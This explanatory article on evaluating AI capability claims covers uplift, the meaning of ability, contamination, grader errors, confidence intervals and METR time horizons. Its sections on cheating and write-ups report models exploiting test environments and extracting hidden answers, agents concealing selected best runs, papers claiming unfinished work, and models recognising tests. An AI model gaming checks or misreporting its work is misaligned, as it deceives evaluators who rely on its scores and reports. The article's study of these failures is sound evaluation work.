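# Evaluating claims about what a single AI system can accomplish

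## What a capability claim says and how to state it so that it can be tested

A capability claim is a statement about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, or what people can do with its help. Examples include "this system proved an open conjecture in mathematics", "programmers work faster with this system", and "this system cannot help a novice make a weapon". Developers, the companies that train AI systems, make such claims when they release a product. Evaluators, who test the systems from inside or outside those companies, also make them, and newspapers repeat them in shorter form.

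Several developers have said they will add safeguards when a system reaches certain levels of capability, called thresholds. A finding that a new system has reached a threshold can delay or restrict its release. Developers report the tests behind such findings in a system card, a document about a new model. Capability testing is also an important part of many governments' response to AI, as the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) observe in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*. Overestimating a system can lead to hasty deployment and over-reliance, while underestimating it can lead to complacency and too little investment in safety, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026).

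### Basic terms

A model is a trained network, identified by name and version. Training fixes its weights, a very large set of numbers. A language model takes in text and computes a score for each possible next fragment. It can open a file or run a program only through other software, called the harness, which gives the model tools, memory and instructions and controls when the work stops. The model, harness, tools and computing budget together make up a system, and tests measure the system even when the headline names only the model.

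An agent is one running copy of a system that takes actions over many steps, such as searching a program's code, editing it and running it. An agent's transcript is the full record of what it read, wrote and did. Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get a system's best performance on a task, such as rewording the instructions, adding solved examples, supplying better tools or allowing more time. These choices can change a score considerably, so a low score may reflect poor elicitation of a capable model.

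A baseline is what would have happened without the system, or with an older one. Uplift is the change that access to a system causes in people's performance, compared with a stated baseline. Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) uses the word for studies of how bad actors could do real-world harm with AI. The developer Anthropic similarly focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but gives no method for measuring uplift. OpenAI, another developer, has used the word for the difference in performance between model versions, with no human users in the comparison.

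The same guidelines find that many thresholds refer to increasing what humans can do without specifying whether those humans already have AI tools. This baseline matters because a system may give large uplift over a web search but almost none over last year's model.

### Five kinds of claim

A headline such as "AI can now find security flaws in software" could be based on any of at least four claims, and a fifth claim contradicts it.

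- The system did it once: it found one real flaw in one program. A single case is enough, provided that someone has confirmed the flaw and that the transcript shows how the system found it.
- The system can do it reliably under stated conditions: with $100 of computing per program, it finds a flaw in seven of every ten programs of a certain type. This takes a set of tasks that the evaluator fixed in advance and a count of every attempt, failures included.
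- People do it better with the system: testers who have access find more flaws in a week than testers who do not. The evidence is a comparison between people, preferably a randomized trial, which assigns people or tasks by chance to work with or without the system.
- Its use will change the world on a large scale: break-ins will become far more common. Tests of the system supply only part of the evidence here. The rest concerns how many people will use it, what else an attacker needs, and how defenders will respond.
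- The system cannot do it, even with good elicitation. This is an inability claim, and failed attempts support it only to the extent that the evaluators made a serious effort to get a success.

Evidence for one of these claims often provides little support for the others. *About FrontierMath* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes AI's recent results on open mathematics problems as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research, and adds that several questions remain, including how often the systems succeed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) discusses the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce successes and keep quiet about failures, which leaves the public with "a numerator without a denominator". A system's reliability also does not determine its uplift. A system that fails nine times in ten may still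 help experts who recognize a good answer at once, and a very reliable system may add nothing for people who already do the task well.

### What "can" means

Harding and Sharadin begin with the account of ability that they think most practitioners use, which is that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of background conditions. These conditions include the wording of the instructions, the tools, and the rule for choosing each next word. The account requires more than one lucky success, and it allows for a model that fails with one set of instructions and succeeds with another. Its weakness is that it also counts answers that are correct by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but the model has not added anything. Memorized answers raise the same problem on a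 larger scale. Harding and Sharadin cite research which found that GPT-4 had largely memorized a public set of test questions about cause and effect.

Harding and Sharadin propose a conditional analysis of model abilities. A model M is able to do φ if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which this conditional holds reliably across the test questions: if the best explanation of M's output is that the output is aimed at φ, then M succeeds at φ. For convenience, they call a model "trying" when its output is best explained this way, but they do not mean to credit models with intentions.

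Harding and Sharadin propose changing the question to find out whether an output is aimed at a task. The answer to "what is 23 + 34" should change if 24 replaces 23, but not if the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34". A model that is following an order to answer 57 fails this check because it still answers 57 when 24 replaces 23. The evaluator puts many questions to the model under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not aimed at the task, and looks for a set of conditions under which the remaining outputs are reliably correct. The rule for discarding outputs matters because a careless evaluator could dismiss any failure as a non-attempt. Harding and Sharadin therefore ask for a test registered in advance, and they are wary of ability claims about a model that tries on only a narrow range of questions.

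This analysis explains why inability claims are much harder to support than the others. An evaluator can show an ability by finding one set of conditions under which the model succeeds, but to show an inability they would have to rule out every set of conditions, and nobody can test them all.

A well-known objection to the conditional analysis is that it can count a model as able to do something it could never be made to attempt. Training models to refuse harmful requests seems to leave most of the underlying ability in place, because a cleverly worded request or a little further training brings it back. But suppose the training were so thorough that no instruction could ever get a model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say that the model had lost the ability, yet the conditional analysis would still count it as able if it would succeed when it tried. Philosophers raised the same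 difficulty about human abilities in the 1960s. Harding and Sharadin accept that the case is a problem and suggest a further requirement that the model have some action practically available to it, meaning one it has a real probability of producing, such that trying that action would typically lead to success. They treat the perfectly trained model as hypothetical for now. For ordinary tests, they conclude that it is worth reporting how often a system attempts a task as well as how often it succeeds when it does.

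### A form for capability claims

Most of what a reader needs in order to judge a claim fits into eleven entries.

- Model and version: the exact name, and whether it was a pre-release copy.
- Harness: the software around the model, its tools, and any access to the internet.
- Number of agents: how many ran at once, and whether they could exchange messages.
- Computing budget: money, hours, or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), per attempt and in total.
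- Human help: who chose the task, wrote the instructions, stepped in during the run and picked out the good results.
- Task: what the system had to do, and whether its training data might already have contained a solution.
- Success criterion: what counted as success, who or what checked it, and whether the evaluator set it beforehand.
- Number of attempts: all of them, including the abandoned ones.
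- Success rate: successes divided by attempts, with a note on whether the attempts were at many tasks or repeatedly at one.
- Baseline: what people, or an older system, would have achieved.
- Claimed effect: which of the five kinds of claim the author is making, and how large the effect is.

If a reader cannot fill in an entry, the evidence has a gap. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Tao complains about such gaps: failures and costs are not disclosed, and it is unclear how much guidance mathematicians gave or how much of a solution was already in the literature.

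### What counts as one system

The number of agents is a hard entry to fill in because it depends on what the claim is about. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which turns text fragments into scores, and treat everything else as background conditions. They regard this choice as largely conventional. Their rule of thumb is that whatever evaluators hold fixed across all tests of a model may count as part of it. When software chains many model calls in complex ways, they think it is appropriate to regard the whole arrangement as a new model.

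In the sentence "the AI translated a large program into another language", "the AI" could mean a set of weights or the whole system a developer offers. If it means the weights, the claim is about what someone could get the network to do with a suitable harness, which matters to a person worried about the weights being stolen. A firm that buys access through the developer's website needs a claim that also covers the developer's harness and filters. If a perfect content filter screens the model's output, for example, the combined system can't produce harmful text even though the model still can.

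If "the AI" means one agent, the claim is narrower and often false, because each agent in a large project may handle only a few files. If it means a thousand agents that exchange messages, the claim also covers how they divide the work and their combined budget. Such groups exist. For example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

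Whether a claim treats each agent or the whole group as the system also changes the success rate. Suppose a thousand agents work separately on one problem, each with a 1% chance of solving it. If their results are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. "Each agent fails 99 times in 100" and "the group almost always succeeds" therefore describe the same facts. The second description also depends on having an easy way to find a correct answer among a thousand, and the true figure would be lower if copies of one model fail in the same ways, as they may well do.

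### The form applied to a software project and a mathematics test

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript code and includes tools for building and testing it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig but wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents did the translation in May 2026. FrontierMath Erdős, a test that Epoch AI published in September 2026, consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty.

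| Entry | Port of Bun to Rust | FrontierMath Erdős, scored run |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Pre-release Claude Fable 5, for "much of" the work | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra |
| Harness | Claude Code, with about 50 workflows | Epoch AI's published harness, with mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers |
| Number of agents | About 64 at the peak | One per conjecture, able to delegate to subagents |
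| Computing budget | 11 days; about $165,000 at list prices | $300 and 72 hours per conjecture; roughly $20,000 in all |
| Human help | One engineer throughout | None during an attempt |
| Task | Translate 535,496 lines of Zig, keeping the program's behavior | Prove or disprove each conjecture |
| Success criterion | Bun's existing tests pass on six platforms | A proof checker accepts a formal proof of the exact statement |
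| Number of attempts | One, with several false starts | One per conjecture |
| Success rate | 1 of 1 | 2 of 68 (3%) |
| Baseline | Sumner's estimate: three engineers for about a year | No known solutions; four other models solved 0 of 68 each |
| Claimed effect | "One engineer can do a lot more today than a year ago" | A current system can solve some open problems of real interest on its own |

The harness and human help listed for Bun were important to the result. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the proposed change and were told to assume it was wrong. Before the main run, Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on 3 of the 1,448 files. He monitored the output for most of the 11 days. He had the instructions changed when agents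 undid each other's work, and again when they put empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not compile. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". "Claude rewrote Bun in 11 days" is therefore a poor summary, because a system of dozens of agents did the work under the supervision of the person who knew the program best.

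The success criterion was demanding. The tests existed before the port and did not depend on the language Bun was written in. On one Linux platform there were 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and then broke. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Sumner's team has fixed all 19.

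The baseline is the weakest entry because three engineers for a year is Sumner's own judgment, and no team did the work by hand for comparison. By that estimate, the system saved nearly three years of labor. Sumner also gives a second baseline, in which the system made the port possible, because without AI he would realistically not have attempted it and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. The 11 days cover only the time until the new code became the main version of the program, which Sumner was not yet confident enough to release. Eleven rounds of automated security review followed, and in July users could get the new version only as a preview.

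Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. Willison, an outsider, was able to check at least one part of the account. He searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust source files, which is good evidence that the translated program was in everyday use. The port is therefore a well-supported case of a system doing something once. It provides only one expert's estimate about one project as evidence that engineers in general do more with such systems.

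FrontierMath Erdős comes closer to a claim about reliability, because Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the problems in advance and reported every result. A solution had to be a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. Lean removes most of the judgment from grading but makes the task harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI proof from outside the test that filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but took 1.2 million lines in Lean. A failed attempt may therefore have contained a correct idea that the agent could not formalize for $300, so Epoch AI limits its result to "in this scaffold, at this budget" ("scaffold" is another word for harness).

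The agents' real budget was higher than the planned $300. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the harness charged each attempt at the prices of an older model, which were about half the real ones. Attempts that ran to the limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and removed one disproof that had cost $405, so the same run gives 3 of 68 at the agents' real budget and 2 of 68 at $300. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, because the budget display showed about $160 when an agent had really spent $300, and an agent with the true figure might have paced its work differently.

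Epoch AI also made further attempts with larger budgets and varied harnesses. Across all attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved 5 of the 68 conjectures at least once, at a computing cost of over $220,000. "Solved five" and "solves 3%" are both accurate, but they are different kinds of claim. Neither figure shows that the system solves a few of these problems dependably and does not solve most of them at these budgets. On the five solved conjectures it succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, including 6 of 6 on one of them, while on 56 others it failed in all 172 attempts. The 3% is therefore not the chance of success on any given problem. If it were, six successes in six independent attempts would have a probability of less than one in a billion.

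Later results need the same care. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page it updates, counts 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. That count includes solutions by anyone, at any cost and with any amount of human help. Epoch AI keeps it separate from the scores, which still rest on one attempt per problem at $300.

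## Checking that the recorded successes are real

A success rate is calculated from a grader's passes and failures, often without anyone reading the work itself. The grader may be a program that runs tests on the agent's code, or a second language model that reads the agent's report and answers questions about it. A pass may be false because the system had seen the answer before, the grader accepted wrong work, or the agent found a way to get the score without doing the task or described work it never did. Someone may also have picked the best of many runs and reported it as if it were the only one. Even a real success can mislead if the model behaved differently because it recognized the test.

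### Answers the system had already seen

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. Public tests are especially likely to be contaminated because developers collect much of their training text from the internet. An agent with web access can also look up an answer during the test.

One sign of contamination is an answer containing a detail that the system could not have worked out from the task, such as a variable name that appears only in the official solution. Another is a sharp drop in the score when the evaluator rewords the questions or replaces them with new ones of equal difficulty.

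SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 tasks from open-source projects. The system receives a description of a fault and has to change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes. The original programmers' repairs are public, and in February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models' training data had included some of the problems. A model that passes one of those may be reproducing a repair from its training data, so the pass is weaker evidence that it can fix a fault nobody has repaired yet.

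### Graders that make mistakes

OpenAI also audited the grading tests for 138 of the tasks, or 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. For example, a test can require a particular function name that the task description never mentions.

OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Tests that reject correct work cause failures, so they are likely to be more common in that group. The audit found about 82 tasks with this flaw, so the share for the whole benchmark is at least 16%, even if none of the other 362 tasks has it. The audit provides much less evidence about graders that accept wrong work, since those errors would mostly be among the tasks that models pass.

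The two problems also interact, because when a test rejects most correct solutions, a system that has memorized the official one has an advantage over a system that solves the problem in its own way. A very high score on a benchmark with many such tests is therefore a reason to suspect contamination. OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

### Cheating, and the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

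METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids (METR 2026). Applying this definition doesn't require judging the model's intentions. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

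A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes at a given success rate. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, but the result depended on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
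| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the first figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The last figure equals nearly seven weeks of full-time work, although the test's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day.

None of the three rules settles the question. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure accurately describes the run, since the agent did not do the task, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have succeeded if the shortcut had been closed. Counting the attempt as a success gives credit for finding a weakness in the test environment. That is a real skill, and a worrying one for computer security, but it has little to do with how long the task would take a person, since an agent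 can copy an answer to a 20-hour problem as quickly as an answer to a 20-minute one.

Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating seems like a reasonable compromise, and it resembles Harding and Sharadin's proposal to discard outputs that were not aimed at the task. It works if the cheating is spread evenly over the tasks. Here it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the estimate had to rely on the other tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

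All three rules also count an attempt as a success if its cheating goes undetected. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate depends partly on the test. Finding out how the model would do on the same tasks with the loopholes closed would take new runs. METR regards none of its figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

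Cheating of this kind can look like originality. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions that agents produced for AI development tasks, each the best of three attempts for a pairing of model and task. Most solutions combined established techniques. When agents departed from these, they more often exploited a loophole in the scoring than produced a new approach that held up. An evaluator who can read only a few transcripts should therefore start with the surprising successes.

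### Selected runs

Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores because training is partly random. If an agent makes 20 identical training runs with normally distributed scores, the best score will average almost 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. An agent that reports only its best run will seem to have found an improvement when it has changed nothing.

This happened in InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can discover a new training method on their own. The agents had to match the improvement from a recent paper that the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). That paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could find a different method if it worked as well. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the paper's gains, after experiments that used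 thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

The agents' own reports were more favorable. According to the summary of the full results in *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. In their reports, they mentioned this selection only in passing or left it out, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. When Epoch AI removed selection that went beyond the task's rules, little of the claimed improvement remained. The test is still early evidence because it compares agents with only one human invention, and another target might have been easier or harder.

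### Write-ups that claim too much

The largest body of evidence on exaggerated reports comes from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a test led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. This produced 15 problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, each with a list of conditions that a successful follow-up would have to meet. Nine systems attempted every problem. They received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions. They had internet access and no time limit, and the harness restarted them up to five times to review and improve their work. Each had to submit a paper with the code and logs behind it.

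None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. In 90, the paper did not match its code; in 85, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence; and in 68, the paper claimed work the agent had not completed. Many had more than one of these faults. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, and the other six systems on none.

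These counts depend on a strict rule that one failed item fails the whole paper. GPT-5.6 Sol met about 89% of the integrity items but still had 9 of its 15 papers rejected. If papers needed to meet only 90% of the items, the three leading systems would pass 13, 9 and 9 of their 15 papers, and the other six would still pass none. Similarly, no paper met every success condition the scientists had set, but GPT-6 Astra met at least 90% of them on 4 of its 15 papers. Missing paperwork also contributed to the failures, as 128 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, while 83 missed the scientific targets.

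Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real values that the agent had attached to the wrong experiment, measurement or run. The rest had no source in the files. Both kinds of number are wrong for someone relying on the paper, but software that copies values straight from the result files into the paper would prevent most of the misplaced ones. The sample is small, and both people who labeled the claims belonged to the research team.

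### Models that recognize a test

METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that recognizes a test may follow rules more carefully than it would in ordinary use, or work out what the grader rewards. It may also perform badly on purpose, which matters most for claims that a model cannot do something. In each case, the score may not reflect how the model behaves outside the test.

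Recognition is easiest to see when the model writes about it. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the working text that a model produces before it answers. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehavior was so visible, and said it could become more worried if a later model showed much less misbehavior. Such a model might have improved or might have learned to avoid detection, and evaluators cannot determine which from an ordinary test before release.

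### Five checks and what they miss

Reading transcripts comes first because it can reveal almost every problem described so far. Lee and colleagues inspected a random sample of 64 from their test and found that in 58 the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for instance, had planned to test four types of mathematical function in two settings but scheduled them in only one. It then based its completion check on the faulty schedule, so the check counted 41 of 41 runs as finished even though four planned runs had never started.

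Reading transcripts is slow. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a team that spent over a hundred hours on the logs from a study of two research questions. Transcripts also omit anything the model did not write down, so a memorized answer may look like a quick solution, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

The second check, using fresh or withheld tasks, directly addresses the problem of memorized answers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used it in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the study behind those hundred hours. They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The answers were not online, and the researchers who wrote those papers could judge the results because they had spent months on the same questions. The agents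 did all the engineering without help, but the researchers firmly rejected both papers the agents produced.

This method has its own bias, because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Withheld tasks are also hard for outsiders to inspect, so faults can go unnoticed for longer. The tasks stay fresh only until someone publishes the answers or a developer trains on them.

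Evaluators can audit a grader by running it on answers they already know to be right or wrong. The right answers should include unusual solutions, to catch tests that are too narrow. The wrong ones should include plausible errors, an empty submission and a few deliberate cheats. Accepting even a small share of wrong answers matters most when real successes are rare. Suppose a system truly solves 5% of the tasks, and the grader accepts every correct solution along with 5% of the wrong ones. The recorded success rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%, and almost half of the recorded successes are false. If the system truly solves 80%, the same grader records 81%, and only about 1% of the recorded successes are false.

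Alfaqeeh and colleagues audited a common way of checking reports, which is to see whether each number appears somewhere in the agent's files. When they gave it numbers they knew were wrong, it accepted 88% of them. Their own checker also looks at whether the surrounding text points to the right result. Human readers agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. However, it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also traceable, so a failure to verify a number is weak evidence that the number is false.

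GPT-6 Astra graded the Carnegie Mellon test and also had the best results in it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with a model from another developer in a different harness. The second judge ranked the developers' systems in the same order but passed twice as many submissions. It was most lenient toward Anthropic's agents, though the difference between developers was not statistically significant. The scientists agreed with the original judge about the direction of the research in every case and about its quality in roughly two thirds, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The finding that most systems often misreport their work is therefore better supported than the exact count of 114. An audit is also limited to the kinds of error that the evaluator thought to include.

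The fourth check is an independent rerun. Prime Intellect, an AI company, asked agents to train a small language model to a set standard in as few steps as possible. The starting method had entered a public leaderboard at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 under the company's own verification rule. A claimed saving of 30 steps would have been smaller than this 40-step discrepancy.

Running the code can also expose faults that don't show in the paper's text. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports on a project in which agents produced 936 studies. Reviews that ran the code and data caught flaws that AI reviewers missed when they read only the text. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise concludes that an automated reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation".

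A rerun is good at exposing luck and selection but may repeat any fault in the design. If the test questions were in the training data, the system will recall the answers again, and any loophole in the grader will still be there. Changing the harness, tasks or grader between runs makes the check stronger, but it also makes a different result harder to interpret, because any of the changes could have caused it.

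Formal proof checking, which Epoch AI used for the Erdős conjectures, is the most reliable of the five methods where it applies, mainly in mathematics and some kinds of software. The result does not depend on how long or fluent the argument is. Evaluators still have to confirm that the proof adds no unproved assumptions and that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0. Overlooking this when translating a conjecture can make the problem much easier, and the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

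The headline claim may also go beyond what the checker verified. Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026) warn in *EPOCH* that people too easily confuse better test scores, finite certificates and theorems. A finite certificate is a result that a computer can confirm directly, such as a single construction with the required properties. It may settle one case of a conjecture but leave the general question open. A proof checker also can't establish whether the main idea came from the system, an earlier paper or the person who wrote the instructions.

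## How much a set of test results shows

Even when every recorded success is real, a few runs give only a rough estimate of how often a system succeeds. An agent makes different choices on each run, so one that succeeds in three of ten runs might succeed in five of the next ten. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete all of its test "The Last Ones", and that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

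### Success rates and their intervals

The observed success rate of 30% is an estimate of the true rate, meaning the share of successes in a very long series of runs under the same conditions. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. For small counts, statisticians often use the Wilson interval. With s successes in n runs, p = s/n and z = 1.96, its two limits are:

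(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10 runs, this is (0.300 + 0.192 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. AISI's result therefore fits both a system that fails almost nine times in ten and one that succeeds more often than not. The result is good evidence that the model can complete this attack, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often it succeeds.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a copy of the model from a later stage of its development, and reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval for this result runs from 31% to 83% and overlaps heavily with the earlier one, so the apparent doubling may be due to chance.

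Fisher's exact test compares the two counts. If the checkpoints were equally good, only chance would decide which of the 20 runs succeeded. Dealing the 9 successes and 11 failures at random into two groups of ten would split the successes 3 and 6, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually want it below 5% before they call a difference established. The counts don't show that the checkpoints are equally good either, because ten runs each are too few to tell. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

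AISI had other evidence of improvement, as the newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control equipment that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Counting steps can help too, since a pass-or-fail count doesn't distinguish a run that stops at step 31 from one that stops at step 2. The first checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. The steps are not equally hard, though, so completing 22 does not mean the model was about two thirds of the way to being able to do the attack.

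### When every run fails

A system with a true success rate of p fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large (the "rule of three"). After 100 straight failures, the true rate could still be about 3%. After 10, the rule gives 30%, and the exact bound is 26%.

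The first Mythos Preview checkpoint did not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI does not give the number of attempts. If there were ten, the true success rate could have been as high as 26%, and the rise from 0 of 10 to 3 of 10 would have a p-value of 0.21. The rule also applies to the Erdős conjectures that GPT-6 Astra never solved. It made about three attempts at each, and after three failures its true success rate on a conjecture could still be as high as 63%.

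### Many runs of one task

Ten more runs of The Last Ones would narrow the interval for the success rate on that network, but they would provide almost no evidence about other networks. After a thousand runs, an evaluator would know the success rate to within about three percentage points, but only for that network. Supporting a claim about "company networks" requires testing a sample of different ones.

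The same problem affects tests that run each task several times. AISI averages five runs in its capture-the-flag tests, in which a system must break into a target and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level. Suppose such a test had 20 tasks with five runs each, and a system succeeded in 70 of the 100 runs. If all the runs were independent, the interval would be 60% to 78%. But if the system always passed some tasks and always failed the others, the test would contain only 20 independent results, 14 of them successes, and the interval would be 48% to 85%.

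Most tests fall between these extremes. Evaluators can allow for this by treating the task, rather than the run, as the unit when they calculate the interval. The result still applies only to tasks similar to those in the test.

### One try, one success in several tries, or success every time

A success rate can mean the chance of success on a single try, the chance of at least one success in k tries, or the chance of success on all k. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, these chances are p, 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k, respectively.

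| Measure | Formula | p = 30%, k = 5 | p = 90%, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in one try | p | 30% | 90% |
| At least one success in k tries | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 83% | 99.999% |
| Success in all k tries | p^k | 0.2% | 59% |

The one-try rate is the right measure when someone asks once and uses the answer. The chance of at least one success in k tries is better when failures do little harm and someone can recognize a success, as with a mathematician who has a proof checker or an attacker who can retry unnoticed. The chance of success in all k tries matters for unattended work where any failure does harm, such as paying invoices. A system with a 90% one-try rate has a 41% chance of getting at least one of five payments wrong.

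Uncertainty about p makes the other measures uncertain too. The interval for The Last Ones is 11% to 60%, so the chance of at least one success in five tries could be anywhere from 43% to 99%.

The formulas can also mislead when applied to an average over many tasks. A system that averages 30% might have a 30% chance on every task, in which case it would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. Or it might always succeed on 30% of the tasks and never on the rest, in which case its rate would be 30% whether it had to succeed once in five tries or all five times. An evaluator should therefore calculate the measure for each task separately and then average the results.

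### How METR calculates a time horizon

A success rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so 70% on one test may be less impressive than 20% on another. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by using the time humans take to complete tasks as a common scale. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers (2025) introduced this five-step method.

1. People with relevant expertise do the tasks while METR times them. The original set combined two collections of longer software and research tasks, called HCAST and RE-Bench, with 66 shorter new ones.
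2. The system attempts the same tasks, and METR records its successes and failures.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% toward 0% as tasks get longer. One way to write it is P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α), where P is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and α that best match the results.
4. When t equals h, the formula gives P = 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes through 80%, which works out as h / 4^(1/α).
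5. METR repeatedly draws a new random sample from its own tasks and fits the curve again. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's older task set, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points imply an α of about 0.58, which is quite a flat curve. It predicts 72% success on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but a few faulty short tasks could change that figure completely.

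METR (2026) explains that the horizon measures the human labor an agent can replace at a 50% success rate, and that agents usually finish much faster than people do. People often misread the horizon as the length of time an agent can work by itself.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To locate the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the system usually passes and some that it usually fails. METR acknowledged in a February 2026 progress report that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Once a system passes most of the longest tasks, the results set a lower limit on its horizon but hardly limit how long it could be.

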